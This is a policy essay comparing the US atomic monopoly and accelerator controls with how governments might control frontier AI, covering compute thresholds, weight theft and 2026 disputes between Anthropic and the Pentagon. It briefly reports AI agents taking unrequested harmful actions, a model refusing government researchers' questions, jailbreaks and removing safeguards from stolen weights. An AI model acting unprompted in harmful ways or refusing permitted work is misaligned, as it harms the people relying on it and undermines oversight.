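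Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, argue that AI will affect the balance of power mostly through the main functions of a state. These include deterring and using force, supplying the resources behind national power, and understanding a changing situation. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security: Beyond Weapons to the Foundations of Power*, takes this to mean that these effects will matter more than autonomous weapons or cyber operations. On that view, a government might gain more from cheap, plentiful analysis than from a new missile.

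OpenAI, which published the paper by Pruet and colleagues, has a commercial interest in how useful governments think AI is. The paper draws on interviews with senior national security figures, which are better evidence of what such people expect than of what AI can do. The closest measurements of what it can do are in software engineering. AISI calculates from the results of the research non-profit METR that the length of software task that models can complete with 80% reliability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. But a program either passes its tests or fails them, and much government work has no such check. Replacing soldiers would also take large numbers of drones or robots.

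The labour argument is therefore more speculative than the cyber one, although it may matter more for power inside a country. A government that needs fewer people to carry out its orders depends less on people's willingness to obey. Governments have already begun to use frontier models in national security work, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In its principles for these partnerships, OpenAI accepts that government use of AI can "concentrate state power" and reduce human judgement in important decisions.

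### Accelerators and AI compared

The table sets accelerators beside frontier models on the points that matter most for government control.

| | Particle accelerators | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Companies supply hospitals and factories; governments pay for the largest research machines | Mainly private companies |
| Cost | $1.4 billion for the Spallation Neutron Source; far less for a hospital machine | Very high for training; $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy |
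| Visibility | The most powerful machines need large sites | Training needs large data centres; a copy of the weights is easy to hide |
| Ease of copying | Every new machine needs its own parts and builders | Anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost |
| Civilian use | Nearly all machines are civilian, and very few could make a dangerous amount of fissile material | Civilian users rely on the same models that have the dangerous capabilities |
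| A single threshold for danger | Roughly, the number of neutrons a second | None; thresholds differ by field and developer |

Who builds the technology matters because a government can restrict its own machines by giving an order, but for frontier AI it has to deal with companies. In a 2024 policy paper, the Hoover Institution described AI innovation as led by the private sector. A government that wants a frontier model for military use must therefore buy access, compel a company to provide it or build its own model, while the same companies still serve civilian customers.

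Accelerators and AI also differ in when their costs arise. An accelerator that made plutonium would be expensive to build, and each additional kilogram would take more electricity and time. With AI, most of the expense comes before the first use. Once a developer has trained a model, each attack that uses it costs little.

Dangerous and civilian uses overlap much more for AI than for accelerators. Unlike the owner of a hospital accelerator, an AI developer can turn a harmless version of its product into a dangerous one by changing the settings. AISI ran the Zero Energy test on Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI offers most customers a restricted Astra and plans to give approved defenders more of its cyber capability through its Daybreak Blue programme. The restrictions are imperfect. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round them, up from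 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Licensing is convenient because a developer can sell one model at several levels of access, limiting the dangerous functions while still serving the public. This also makes a state monopoly easy to set up, since a government could become the only customer with the full version and the public might notice little difference.

A regulator would also struggle to find one number that separates harmless models from dangerous ones. OpenAI's "High" level, below "Critical", covers models that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions. The two levels differ largely in how much a model can do and how much of that it can do on its own. A model might reach the top level in cybersecurity and remain below the threshold in biology.

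Test results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI limits its task-length measurements to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones it allowed 100 million, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. CFG noted in 2024 that governments had no multilateral consensus on whether advanced AI counted as a dual-use technology, although the Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act recognised dual-use risks.

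### Weights and compute as points of control

Control is weakest over the weights. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring, try to train away its refusals and pass on further copies. A rival can also develop a similarly capable model independently. OpenAI thinks frontier cyber capability is unlikely to remain concentrated, and AISI found that two open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

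Compute is easier to control because chips are physical objects that a government can count and trace, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. The shortest possible training time is

*t* = *C* / *R*

where *C* is the number of computing operations that training requires and *R* is the number that the chips perform each second. California's legal definition of a frontier model gives a convenient value for *C*, 10²⁶ operations, although it does not mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Suppose that a real training run achieves 40% of that. A university with 300 such chips would need about 26 years. A company with 100,000 would need about a month.

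The calculation resembles the one for neutrons and plutonium. Small facilities are too slow, and those that are fast enough are hard to hide. A government can look for orders for tens of thousands of chips and for buildings with the power supply to run them. But it cannot tell from the outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or doing ordinary commercial work, so it would still need access to records or company staff.

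The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics, whereas *C* can fall as developers find better methods. AISI's results show how quickly models can also become more efficient to run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for about 60% less than GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429. A limit on training compute that is strict enough today could miss equally capable models later, unless the government keeps lowering it. Each reduction would also bring additional harmless models under control.

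Running a model also takes compute, but far less than training it. If a successful attack costs around $168, a criminal group with stolen weights would not need a large data centre. Doing the work of thousands of analysts, however, would require many copies running at once on many chips. Limits on compute could slow a government or company that wanted a huge AI workforce, but would do little to stop a small group that needed only one copy for a cyberattack.

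### Which nuclear lessons carry over

The most useful lesson from nuclear policy is to control a scarce physical input. A bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips. Governments can restrict either input without suppressing all knowledge of the subject.

Kemp's warning about poorly supervised routes also applies to AI. A government that watches only large training runs could miss stolen weights, or an older model improved with further training. The Department of Energy's rule on accelerators depends on knowing what a customer intends. An AI developer faces the same problem many times a day, when a user who asks for help with a software flaw could be planning to repair it or to exploit it.

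Nuclear accounting has no good equivalent for model weights. If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors can find that it is missing, but nothing is missing after someone copies a model. A bomb also uses up its material, while any number of attackers with enough hardware can use the same weights. Governments must also consider what AI agents might do unprompted, since some took harmful actions in 2026 that nobody had requested. Export rules for accelerators need to consider only what people might do with them, because an accelerator does not choose its own targets.

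Reserving the dangerous capability for the state would also affect civilians more than reserving plutonium does. A government that kept the full version of a frontier model to itself would decide how well hospitals, companies and its own critics could defend their computers.

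## How the United States gained and lost its atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until August 1949. In 1946 Congress also made the federal government the sole lawful owner of fissile material inside the country. This domestic monopoly outlasted the international one, and for weapons it still holds. Because the two monopolies did not end together, the American case helps to separate what each gave the government.

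### From the cyclotron to the calutron

By 1932 Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had developed the cyclotron, a research accelerator in which a magnet keeps particles on a spiral path while an electric field repeatedly speeds them up. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, credits cyclotron experiments with the discovery of plutonium and of technetium, the first artificial element.

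The American government came to atomic research late and spent little at first. In October 1939 President Roosevelt's uranium committee set aside $6,000 for uranium and graphite. The early case for a bomb came largely from Britain, where the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in March 1940 that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough. A British government committee agreed the following year, and Nagamiya says its reports had a profound effect in Washington. Britain was short of money and being bombed by Germany, so it came to rely on American industry to enrich the uranium.

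Lawrence used university and federal money to convert Berkeley's 37-inch cyclotron into a test machine for separating uranium isotopes. His laboratory then adapted its 184-inch cyclotron for the same purpose, according to *Nuclear Testing and Fallout Programs at the University of California*. Such machines were called calutrons, a contraction of "California University Cyclotron" (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008, *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*). The Berkeley machine became the model for the calutrons at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the Nuclear Museum.

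Between June 1944 and July 1945 the Oak Ridge calutrons enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A separate programme there used gaseous diffusion, and Nagamiya considers both methods critical. Together the two methods produced so little enriched uranium that the United States dropped the uranium bomb without first testing one.

Universities owned the early cyclotrons, but only a government at war was likely to pay for Oak Ridge. The government therefore became the sole user of the finished technology by building it, without a licensing law to push private users aside. In the third premise of the argument about power, restriction comes before sole use, but in the atomic case peacetime restriction preserved the government's position as sole user, which public spending and wartime secrecy had already created.

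### Japan's cyclotrons

After Japan surrendered, American policy banned any research that could help Japan wage war again, including all work on atomic energy, but the occupation's instructions exempted equipment suitable for civilian use. In October 1945 Yoshio Nishina, a physicist at the Riken research institute in Tokyo, asked to run a cyclotron for biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. The occupation authorities first agreed, then referred the matter to Washington and withdrew their permission, as Low (2006) recounts in *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*. The Nuclear Museum attributes the reversal to the Secretary of War.

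On 20 November Thomas Smith, a US Navy officer who spoke Japanese, visited Bunsaku Arakatsu at Kyoto University. Arakatsu proudly showed him the cyclotron, and Smith said he had orders to destroy it. Arakatsu objected that it had no military use, but this made no difference. Four days later, army engineers began to dismantle four cyclotrons at the same time, one in Kyoto, one in Osaka and two at Riken. Early reports counted five because soldiers in Osaka had mistaken another piece of equipment for a cyclotron.

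*Wanton Act of Barbarism Alleged* (1945), a report in New Zealand's Manawatu Times, first described the machines as equipment capable of making atomic bombs. It then printed a protest from scientists at Oak Ridge, who called the destruction "wanton and stupid", compared it to the German burning of the library at Louvain, and insisted that a cyclotron was a scientific instrument and "in no way a bomb producer". Time magazine quoted another part of the protest, in which the scientists said that men who could not tell a useful research machine from a 16-inch gun had no place in authority.

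The scientists were right about these four machines, which were far too small to make material for a bomb, but their claim was too strong for cyclotrons in general. Lawrence had made his first uranium separator out of a laboratory cyclotron, so a country with cyclotrons already has some of the magnets and skilled people it would need to separate uranium the same way. But it would still have to build a plant like Y-12, which an occupied country could hardly have done unnoticed. The raids removed very little danger and ended the medical and biological work that Nishina had proposed.

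The order was apparently a mistake. Low traces it to the office of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Groves asked one of his staff to "secure" the Japanese cyclotrons, and someone seems to have taken this to mean destroying them. The request went through the office of the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, to General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation. MacArthur's headquarters soon told reporters that the decision came from a higher authority, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945).

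Australia also asked for an explanation. In Acheson's letter, *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)*, the State Department promised to inquire. In January 1946 it admitted that the War Department had issued the order without proper consideration and called the action "a matter of regret".

This was neither misuse nor abuse of control as defined earlier, since nobody seems to have intended the harm. A few officials had authority over machines they did not understand, and the people who did could not object in time. The occupation later brought in two American physicists, Harry Kelly and Gerald Fox, as advisers. The ban on atomic research remained, and the authorities registered Japanese scientists who knew the subject and kept them under surveillance.

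### Two bills in Congress

While engineers were breaking up the cyclotrons, Congress was deciding how to govern atomic energy at home. Truman had sent it a special message about this on 3 October 1945, according to the State Department's published records. The first proposal, the May–Johnson bill, came from the War Department and would have allowed serving officers to hold senior posts in a new atomic agency. On 9 October, Groves and two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, testified on the bill before the House Military Affairs Committee. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, objecting to the military's role and the heavy penalties for breaking secrecy, and it stalled in the Senate.

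Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, introduced the rival bill. He wanted a full-time civilian commission. The committee opened its hearings on 27 November 1945, three days after the raids in Japan, and questioned Groves the next day. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on 1 June 1946, and the House passed its version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopaedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman signed a compromise on 1 August.

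The civilians won, with concessions to the armed forces. A Military Liaison Committee could examine all the commission's work on weapons and take disputes to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either secretary could refer a dispute to the President for a final decision. The head of the commission's weapons division had to be a member of the armed forces.

Both bills would have given a federal agency sweeping control over atomic energy. The main fight was over which officials would run it, and hardly anyone in Congress proposed leaving the production of fissile material to the market.

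### What the Atomic Energy Act reserved for the state

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and required it to compensate previous owners. The commission also became "the exclusive owner" of the plants that produced this material, although contractors could operate them. It needed the President's approval at least once a year to manufacture bombs, and the President could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces.

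Congress made an exception that protected most accelerators, so universities could keep their cyclotrons. A laboratory could own a machine that was useful for research if the commission judged that it could not produce enough fissile material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The exception depended on the rate of production, but Congress left the commission to decide what rate was too high.

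Researchers and doctors could apply to the commission for fissile material, in amounts too small for a weapon. Companies needed a licence for any civilian use. Before the commission could license a new kind of use, it had to send Congress a report on the likely social, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. Congress also told the commission to refuse or restrict licences that might help a private company monopolise the industry, though it was less concerned about monopoly by the government.

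The Act thus combined gatekeeping over civilian work with a state monopoly over bombs and the material for them. It controlled information almost as strictly as plutonium. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material, or on using that material to generate power. Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a particular document should be secret, but atomic information was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. People later called such information "born secret". According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the rules, Congress was continuing the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project. A person who disclosed restricted data to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it.

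The Act left some nuclear science open. It directed the commission to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas, and it barred research contracts from restricting publication any further than the law required. But the commission decided which results were secret, and physicists still had to know whether theirs were among them.

Congress also banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until it was satisfied that enforceable international safeguards existed. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, did not produce them. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had contributed technology and staff to the wartime project, and it caused a serious rift with Britain. The law was meant to prevent the spread of atomic weapons, but it may have given Britain another reason to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.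 Congress relaxed the ban with *Public Law 235* (October 1951), which allowed some restricted data to be shared with other nations if the President approved.

### The Soviet test and the Livermore accelerator

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Few physicists should have been surprised that the Soviets succeeded, although many people had expected them to take longer. In October 1945, a press digest by TASS, the Soviet news agency, included a commentator's remark that most scientists thought the Russians would succeed eventually and that Truman did not deny it.

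Spies had helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, gave the Soviets information about the bomb before Congress wrote the Act, and confessed in January 1950. The stricter rules of 1946 came too late to protect that information. Hiroshima had also shown every government that a bomb would work, so secrecy rules could not hide that either.

The loss of the monopoly increased the US government's demand for fissile material. In October 1949 Lawrence described a "great particle reactor" to a congressional subcommittee visiting Berkeley. According to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, this enormous accelerator would produce neutrons to make plutonium, uranium-233 or tritium. Lawrence called an existing accelerator at his laboratory, which used 2.5 megawatts of radio-frequency power, a "toy" by comparison. The current and energy in the final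 design imply a beam power of about 175 megawatts.

Lawrence thought the country would soon need far more neutrons. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on a hydrogen bomb would go ahead. According to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Lawrence expected the bomb to require tritium while stocks of fissile material were shrinking. The United States also depended on uranium from South Africa, where gold mines produced it as a by-product. According to Kemp, the plan was for the accelerator to turn depleted uranium from American enrichment plants into plutonium for weapons, so that the country would no longer need foreign uranium. Officials called it the Materials Testing Accelerator, a name that concealed its purpose.

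By 1952 the vacuum vessel of the first machine, Mark I, stood at a former naval air station in Livermore, but the machine never became a production plant. Officials dropped the project in 1954 because new uranium had been found in the United States and they had concluded that they could not complete the accelerators successfully. Livdahl's *The Livermore MTA Project and Its Influence on Modern Linacs* traces the project's effect on later research accelerators. The country's second nuclear weapons laboratory opened in Livermore in September 1952.

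No private company could have built the accelerator for itself, because the Act reserved any plant with that output for the commission. This monopoly let the government pursue an expensive method without having to sell the product. It also meant that no competitor would test the government's judgement of cost, though in this case the discovery of cheaper uranium did so fairly quickly.

### What the monopoly achieved abroad

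In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945), Groves wrote that he expected the bomb to be a decisive factor in ending the war. He added that if the United States kept its lead, the country would be much safer and world peace much more likely. Historians still argue over how much the bombings contributed to Japan's surrender.

The monopoly seems to have compelled other countries to do little after the war. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe while only the United States had the bomb. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and four months later Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States moved B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain, but it supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade. The monopoly also failed to stop the Soviet bomb programme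 or to get the Soviet Union to accept American terms for international control.

The atomic monopoly may have prevented Soviet actions such as an attack on western Europe. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concludes that American atomic power probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force. He thinks it also made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak. If he is right, the bomb helped deter war but did little to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

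Part of the explanation is that the United States had few bombs, about 13 in mid-1947 according to figures it later declassified. So few bombs might not have decided a war against a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also had some deterrent, because its large army in Europe could have answered an atomic attack by invading western neighbours. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, but it had at most a partial strategic monopoly.

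### What changed at home

The government kept its monopoly inside the United States after the Soviet test. Contractors and licensees still could not give anyone access to restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had approved access. A government agency could therefore exclude even a scientist at a private university from much of nuclear physics.

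In 1954 the commission used this power against Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, by refusing to restore his security clearance. The case against him included his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022 and called the process flawed. The case shows how the power to control access can be used to punish an adviser for his advice, although Oppenheimer's associations would have attracted attention in any case.

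Secrecy about the technology itself did not last as long. Details of the calutron became public between 1946 and 1956, according to Erkman and colleagues. In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN and asked how a large magnet was built. Andre Gsponer, a physicist there, suspected that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. The researcher in charge of the magnet saw nothing unusual in the visit and said the engineer had learned only what was already in the scientific literature. After the 1991 Gulf War, pictures from Iraq showed calutrons. Gsponer co-wrote the report by Erkman and colleagues and has a grievance against the governments that ignored him, but the pictures support his main claim.

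Congress gave less attention to the most important decision, whether to use the bomb, than to the ownership of uranium. The Act made the President the mediator between the civilian commission and the military but contained no rule on using the weapon (*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, The President and the Bomb). From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly all the weapons but could use them only with the President's direct or delegated authority. Some writers argue that this permanently increased the power of the presidency.

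Congress had kept several checks on the control of production. The Senate confirmed the commissioners, and the commission had to keep Congress informed. Congress could also change the law, and in 1954 it let licensed companies own and run reactors. The government's role in nuclear power became closer to deciding who could take part, but it kept its monopoly on weapons.

The evidence is therefore mixed for the fourth premise, that sole use leads to power that existing checks do not contain. One person, the president, gained authority over an extraordinarily destructive weapon with little legal restraint. But a bomb is nearly useless for arresting a critic or winning an election, and American courts and elections continued to function. At home, officials gained power mainly from the rules around the weapon, such as clearances and secrecy. A technology that could watch citizens or carry out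 orders would test the same checks more severely.

### A machine for destroying other states' bombs

The United States could not prevent other countries from building and keeping bombs. In theory, an accelerator that destroyed bombs from a distance would remove that limit. *Defending against nuclear weapons* (Schweber, 2007) describes the physicist Robert Wilson's 1950s proposal to use mobile accelerators against atomic weapons.

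In 2003, *Destruction of Nuclear Bombs Using Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Beam*, by Sugawara, Hagura and Sanami, outlined a far larger proposal to send neutrinos, particles that seldom interact with matter, through the Earth to a bomb on the other side. At an energy of about 1,000 TeV, more than a hundred times what the Large Hadron Collider gives a proton, a neutrino would travel roughly one Earth diameter before hitting anything. Some neutrinos would strike the ground within a few metres of the bomb and produce a shower of other particles, which would cause fission in the bomb's core and heat it.

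The authors calculate that an assembled bomb would explode within minutes at about 3% of its full strength. For a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, which Nagamiya puts at 15 kilotons, that is about 450 tons of TNT. They don't know whether a hydrogen bomb would break or explode completely. A core stored apart from its explosives would melt, which would take longer.

A smaller version would not work, because below 1,000 TeV the heating at the target is proportional to *E*⁴, where *E* is the energy of each neutrino. A machine with a tenth of the energy would produce one ten-thousandth of the heat. With magnets of about the strength available in 2003, the full machine would need a ring about 1,000 kilometres in circumference, which the authors call "totally ridiculous". They hope for magnets almost ten times as strong. Even then, they expect the machine to cost $100 billion or more and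 to draw about 50 gigawatts while running, which they say is more than the total power of Great Britain. The research might take a century.

The operators would also have to know where a bomb was and keep the beam on it for minutes. That might be possible for a bomb in a fixed store, but a missile submarine could move away. *Neutrino Counter Nuclear Weapon* (2008) considers such a beam unlikely in the near future and its radiation hazard politically unacceptable. The paper instead proposes making neutrinos and antineutrinos annihilate each other at the target, which is at least as speculative.

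Sugawara and colleagues believe that no single country could afford their machine, and think it would have to belong to a "World Government" that all countries would create by agreement and that would use the beam to enforce its decisions. Their argument from cost is weak. The machine would cost a hundred billion dollars, about 21 times the price of the Large Hadron Collider, but the United States spends several hundred billion on its armed forces every year, and the machine would need its 50 gigawatts only briefly. The missing technology is a much better reason to think that no country will build one soon.

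They concede that the beam could also hit people, but deny that it would be a weapon of mass destruction. They estimate that it could give a square metre a dose of one sievert, enough to cause radiation sickness, in one second, and that doing the same to ten square kilometres would take more than a year. At the one-second rate, it would take about four months, which is still far too slow for attacking a city. Giving that dose to one person in a known place might take only seconds. The proposal gives member states no way to stop the World Government from using the beam like this, and after disarmament none of them would have a bomb to deter it.

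## How a government can take control of AI

The US government owned the material in its atomic bombs from the beginning, but it does not own the frontier AI models, which private companies built and sell access to. A government that wants control of them therefore has to get it by contract, order or purchase. These methods differ in the legal power they require and in how much control they leave to the companies and their customers. During 2026 the Trump administration used several of the milder methods on American developers.

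### The means, from mildest to strongest

A government can set terms for AI companies as any large customer can, and it needs little more than the authority to spend money. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) lists a memorandum on buying "unbiased AI" and a contract clause for large language models among the American executive's procurement tools. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and keep its other customers. Supply-chain laws make refusal more damaging, because they also let officials bar contractors from using the company's products in government work.

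Officials who test an AI model before release gain information about its abilities that the public lacks, and they may get to use it before anyone else outside the company. In the United States, this testing depends largely on developers' consent, because a presidential order directs federal agencies and does not by itself oblige a private company to hand over a model. European Union law gives officials a right to evaluate models. The developer still decides when to release a model and to whom.

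Export controls can take a product away from people who already use it. Under the main American statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Department of Commerce can forbid a company to send technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals inside the country. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the general law on judicial review of agencies, so a company has fewer grounds to challenge them. Americans remain legally free to use the technology, but a company that cannot easily tell which of its customers are foreign may have to cut off everyone.

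A government with compulsory production powers can demand work that a company would rather not do. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can require companies to accept national defence orders and prioritise them over other customers' orders. The President can also allocate scarce materials and facilities, which for AI might mean chips or time in a commercial data centre. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on the training of very large models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is unclear whether a president could use the Act to obtain a model without its safeguards. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, so a court would have to decide whether an unrestricted model is a new product or the existing one with different settings. The company would keep its ownership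 and any capacity the government did not claim.

A government can also buy shares, if its legislature has provided the money. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting grants that Congress had approved. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies too. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it gives. The United States agreed to hold its Intel shares passively, without a board seat, whereas a Chinese state-backed investor obtained a board seat at ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021 with a stake of only 1%. A passive stake gives officials less control than an export order, but it gives them a financial reason to favour the company over its rivals.

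Nationalising an AI company gives the state ownership of it and the right to decide every use of its technology. An American president probably could not do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress would therefore have to authorise and fund the purchase, as it did for fissile material in 1946. A state that nationalised one AI company would still not control that company's rivals, and the company's staff could resign and join them.

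To create a single national project, the government would merge the leading developers, or fund one of them and forbid the others to train comparable models. It would need a large budget and a law like the Atomic Energy Act to keep newcomers out. Only foreign developers and the holders of model weights already released would remain outside its control.

A president might not need the strongest measures to take control of an AI developer. In the AI policy essay *Locked Down*, Leicht invites readers to consider how quickly a president could use the export rules and the Defense Production Act to turn a private developer into a quasi-governmental body. The 1952 ruling suggests that courts would resist an open seizure. But a series of orders, each defensible by itself, could leave shareholders still owning a company but with very little say over it.

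### Anthropic and the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, which would have left the limits to Congress, the courts and its own lawyers. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, even if the law allowed those uses.

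The negotiations failed, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Four days later, on 3 March 2026, he issued the formal determination, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation kept Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but ordinary customers could keep using it. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in two courts.

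One of the statutes, in Title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. On 27 August a federal court in California rejected the department's use of the statute and issued a permanent injunction, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

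The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) is broader, because it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under this Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can be a risk without a hostile motive. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people could die if a model stopped following instructions during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the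 Act as requiring malicious intent.

Armed forces need tools that work when needed, and they are free to stop buying any that might not. The case for treating the supplier as a security risk was weaker. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, which most software suppliers also have. It also excused the department's failure to follow mandatory procedures as a harmless error.

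FASCSA was a tool for dealing with hostile or compromised suppliers, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) points out that after the ruling, officials could use it against other domestic suppliers whose limits on use conflict with the government's operational needs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They accused the department of deciding first and finding reasons afterwards, and noted that the department was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model.

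On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). At the start of December, the FASCSA designation was therefore still in force but open to challenge, while the California injunction blocked the other designation.

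### Early access and a classified threshold

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It provides for developers to voluntarily let the government preview "covered models" before they are released and before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered.

Leicht explains that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, must define which models the order covers. The government then has four weeks to consider each one. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks and could use a model that is good at this, so it has its own interest in seeing such models early.

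Classifying a threshold prevents outsiders from arguing that it is too high or too low, as they can with California's public threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Some secrecy is defensible because a precise description of a dangerous capability could help an attacker or reveal what the NSA can already do. That risk would justify withholding certain test questions, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the general criteria, the number of models examined or the results of an appeal.

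The administration was divided over the order. According to Leicht, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, fought the original version but won only a slight delay and a shorter review period.

### The export directive of 12 June

A week after the order, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter instructing it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to RUSI, Lutnick justified it by citing technologies essential to national security. The government and the company also disagreed about a possible jailbreak (a way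 of getting a model past its safeguards) that adversaries might exploit.

Anthropic saw no straightforward way to comply with the order on foreign access by blocking only foreigners, so it suspended both models for all customers. Americans lost access too, including any who were using the models to repair security flaws. Part 810, the regulation on nuclear assistance, has a similar rule on foreign employees, but a nuclear supplier can check each of its few known customers, while a company that sells a model over the internet may have millions.

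The suspension was temporary. After a meeting at the G7 summit that month, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company began working with the White House on a way to judge how severe flaws in AI models are. Leicht describes long negotiations in which Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers, which detect dangerous requests so that Fable 5 can refuse them. The administration eventually accepted the model's release. Leicht adds that this solution would not work for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

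RUSI argues that the episode showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, and that it encouraged them to develop their own. A group of British companies announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model at about this time, and the European Commission published a package of measures on technological independence. Both must have been in preparation before 12 June, so the directive can only have strengthened an existing wish for independence. The American ban on nuclear cooperation in 1946 may have had the same effect in Britain.

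### Unofficial holds and an unpublished framework

In other cases officials seem to have asked companies to wait rather than ordering them to. Leicht reports that the government stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, through which selected defenders use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Officials also told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily. Leicht points out that no law gave officials the authority to insist.

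He thinks developers complied partly because they feared something worse and partly because the security implications of their own models alarmed them. RUSI adds that the industry has no shared standard for access, so each company has to bargain with the government alone. A company that officials have just labelled a supply chain risk would find it hard to refuse the next request. Companies may also comply because close ties to the security agencies can bring contracts that their competitors do not get.

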